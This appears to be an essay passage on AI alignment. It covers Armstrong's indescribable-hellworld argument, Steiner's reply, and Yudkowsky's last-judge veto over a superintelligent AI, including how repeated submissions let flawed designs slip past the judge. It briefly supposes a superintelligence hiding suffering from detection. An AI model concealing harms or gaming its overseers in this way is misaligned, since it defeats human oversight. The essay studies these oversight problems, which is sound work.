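An honest assistant might tell the official what is wrong with an attractive future, and critics and debaters do help people find flaws. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), Armstrong asks whether some flaws are too complex for even a perfect assistant to describe to people. By a *hellworld*, he means a world that is terrible by human values, for instance because it contains vast numbers of tortured simulated minds. He thinks an indescribable hellworld must be possible, because people can understand only a limited range of descriptions and nothing guarantees that every world outside this range is good.

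He then adds an AI that is trustworthy and always speaks in ways that increase people's understanding. It may be unable to describe the horrors, but he argues that it could always summarize why the world is bad:

1. A world is a hellworld only if it violates human values.
2. Human values are vague and changeable, so there must be some procedure for establishing what they are, such as working out what people would want after long reflection. Otherwise the word "hellworld" has no meaning.
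3. The AI can state which value the world violates, and which part of the procedure produced that value.
4. This gives people at least a partial understanding of why the world is bad.

Armstrong doubts that it makes sense to say a world violates human values if no honest summary could ever connect it to a violated value. He concludes that a trustworthy AI acting as devil's advocate could steer people away from every hellworld. But he is very skeptical that anyone can build one, and thinks that whoever did would probably have solved the alignment problem already.

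The summary may not be much use to the official. She can't check a claim like "This region violates a value you would hold after forty years of reflection" by going to look, as she could with a claim about a marsh, so she would have to trust the AI. Armstrong's argument makes it plausible that the AI could always give a reason, but not that she could recognize for herself that the reason was sound.

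A longer explanation might solve that problem but change the listener's values. When a reader asked why so few things can be explained without changing people's values, Armstrong replied, "Can you imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without your values changing?" The reader thought the lecture would mainly change people's views about how to get what they want. Armstrong answered that on many subjects people have no settled values until someone asks, and then form them partly in response to how the question is worded. If the official rejects the region after ten years of lessons, she may have discovered that it was bad all along, or the lessons may have given her a new standard. An honest teacher would have to avoid choosing that standard for her, which is harder than avoiding false statements.

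Other readers looked for a kind of badness that no one could explain. One compared it to mathematical truths that a formal system cannot prove, and to bad art, which people can recognize even when they can't say formally what is wrong with it. Armstrong said this was what he feared. The same reader imagined a world that looks like ours, except that animals and people who cannot speak suffer unbearable pain. "But you've just described it to us," Armstrong replied. So suffering can be easy to describe and still very hard to detect. Armstrong's argument assumes that the AI knows about the suffering, and he accepts that a superintelligence might hide it so well that no one could detect it.

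Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, applied the argument to good futures in 2022. An *indescribable heavenworld* would be the best world possible, yet would seem strange and bad however closely one examined it. Steiner argues that there are none, because a good future is good for reasons that make sense to him, if not at first glance then after more thought or with tools whose logic he can follow. If a future still seems bad after all that, he thinks its designers most likely made a mistake.

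This is compatible with Yudkowsky's prediction that a better future would shock us, because shock is a first reaction and Steiner allows for many later ones. Steiner also thinks doubt limits how bad an indescribable hellworld could be, because a preference that could never influence his choices, even after every kind of reflection, must be weak. However, he accepts that there is no single standard for what counts as explainable, so people with different standards may disagree about whether anyone has explained what is wrong.

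Yudkowsky (2004) leaves more room for unexplained reasons. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* sorts what a person would want after further reflection by how hard it would be to explain to her now. She might agree at once, agree after a long education, or find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would give an incomprehensible wish much more weight as a warning than as a recommendation. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, we shouldn't fill our lives with it, but we should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same rule, the official might delay a project because of a warning she doesn't understand, but she shouldn't approve one because of a promise that is just as obscure to her.

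### The last judge

In the same essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer, and had become more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these wishes agree. Because the result might surprise everyone, including the programmers, Yudkowsky considered appointing a *last judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no.

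The main reason for having a judge is that the design may not work as intended, and someone should then be able to stop it. If the judge says no before the AI acts, humanity is no worse off than before. Limiting the judge to a veto keeps the programmers from rewriting the future to suit themselves. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." When a questioner worried that the majority's improved wishes might still allow terrible treatment of a minority, he pointed to the judge's veto as the remaining protection.

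Yudkowsky mostly worries that the last judge would reject a good future. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea. A judge today could reject a better world for equally bad reasons. Yudkowsky doesn't trust his own judgment on such questions either. He writes that if he listed ten moral dilemmas a last judge might face, he would not get all ten right.

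Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on the proposal, illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build such an AI. If they look at the outcome, they may cancel it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, an undetected error may turn their world into paperclips. Looking could also be dangerous, because a simulated future might contain something that takes over the viewer's mind, as in the cruder kinds of siren world. The entry suggests confining the judge to a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the verdict.

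That precaution matters because programmers who know why the judge refused can adjust the next design to please her. Even if they don't know, they can keep submitting designs until she approves one. Yudkowsky would allow three attempts. Arbital warns that after a dozen, the approved design would probably still have flaws and just be the first in which they were hidden.

The better overseer shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that only 1% of designs are good, and that the judge rejects 90% of the bad ones and approves 90% of the good ones. If the programmers learn nothing from each refusal and she judges every design afresh, the risk grows like this:

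| Attempts allowed | Chance that she approves a bad design |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 16 | 77% |
| As many as it takes | 92% |

Taking the first acceptable option was safe in Armstrong's example because acceptable worlds vastly outnumbered deceptive ones. Here, bad designs are so common that most of the designs the judge approves are bad, even though she catches nine in ten of the bad ones. With one attempt, she is still better off than someone inspecting the winner of a huge search, because nobody has chosen the outcome to win her approval. She loses some of that advantage with each further attempt.

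In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg examines a version in which the judge is a model of a person, improved to know more and to have thought longer. The same people would design the judge and the AI, and might build the same mistaken assumption about human minds into both. The judge could then approve a disaster that the original person would have hated.

The people in charge might also switch the veto off. If the judge kept refusing while a rival team was about to launch something worse, they could reasonably suspect that the judge was faulty and go ahead anyway. Cederborg isn't against having a last judge, but he worries that people who have one will put less work into deciding what the AI should aim for. If they trust the judge too much, they might be safer without one.
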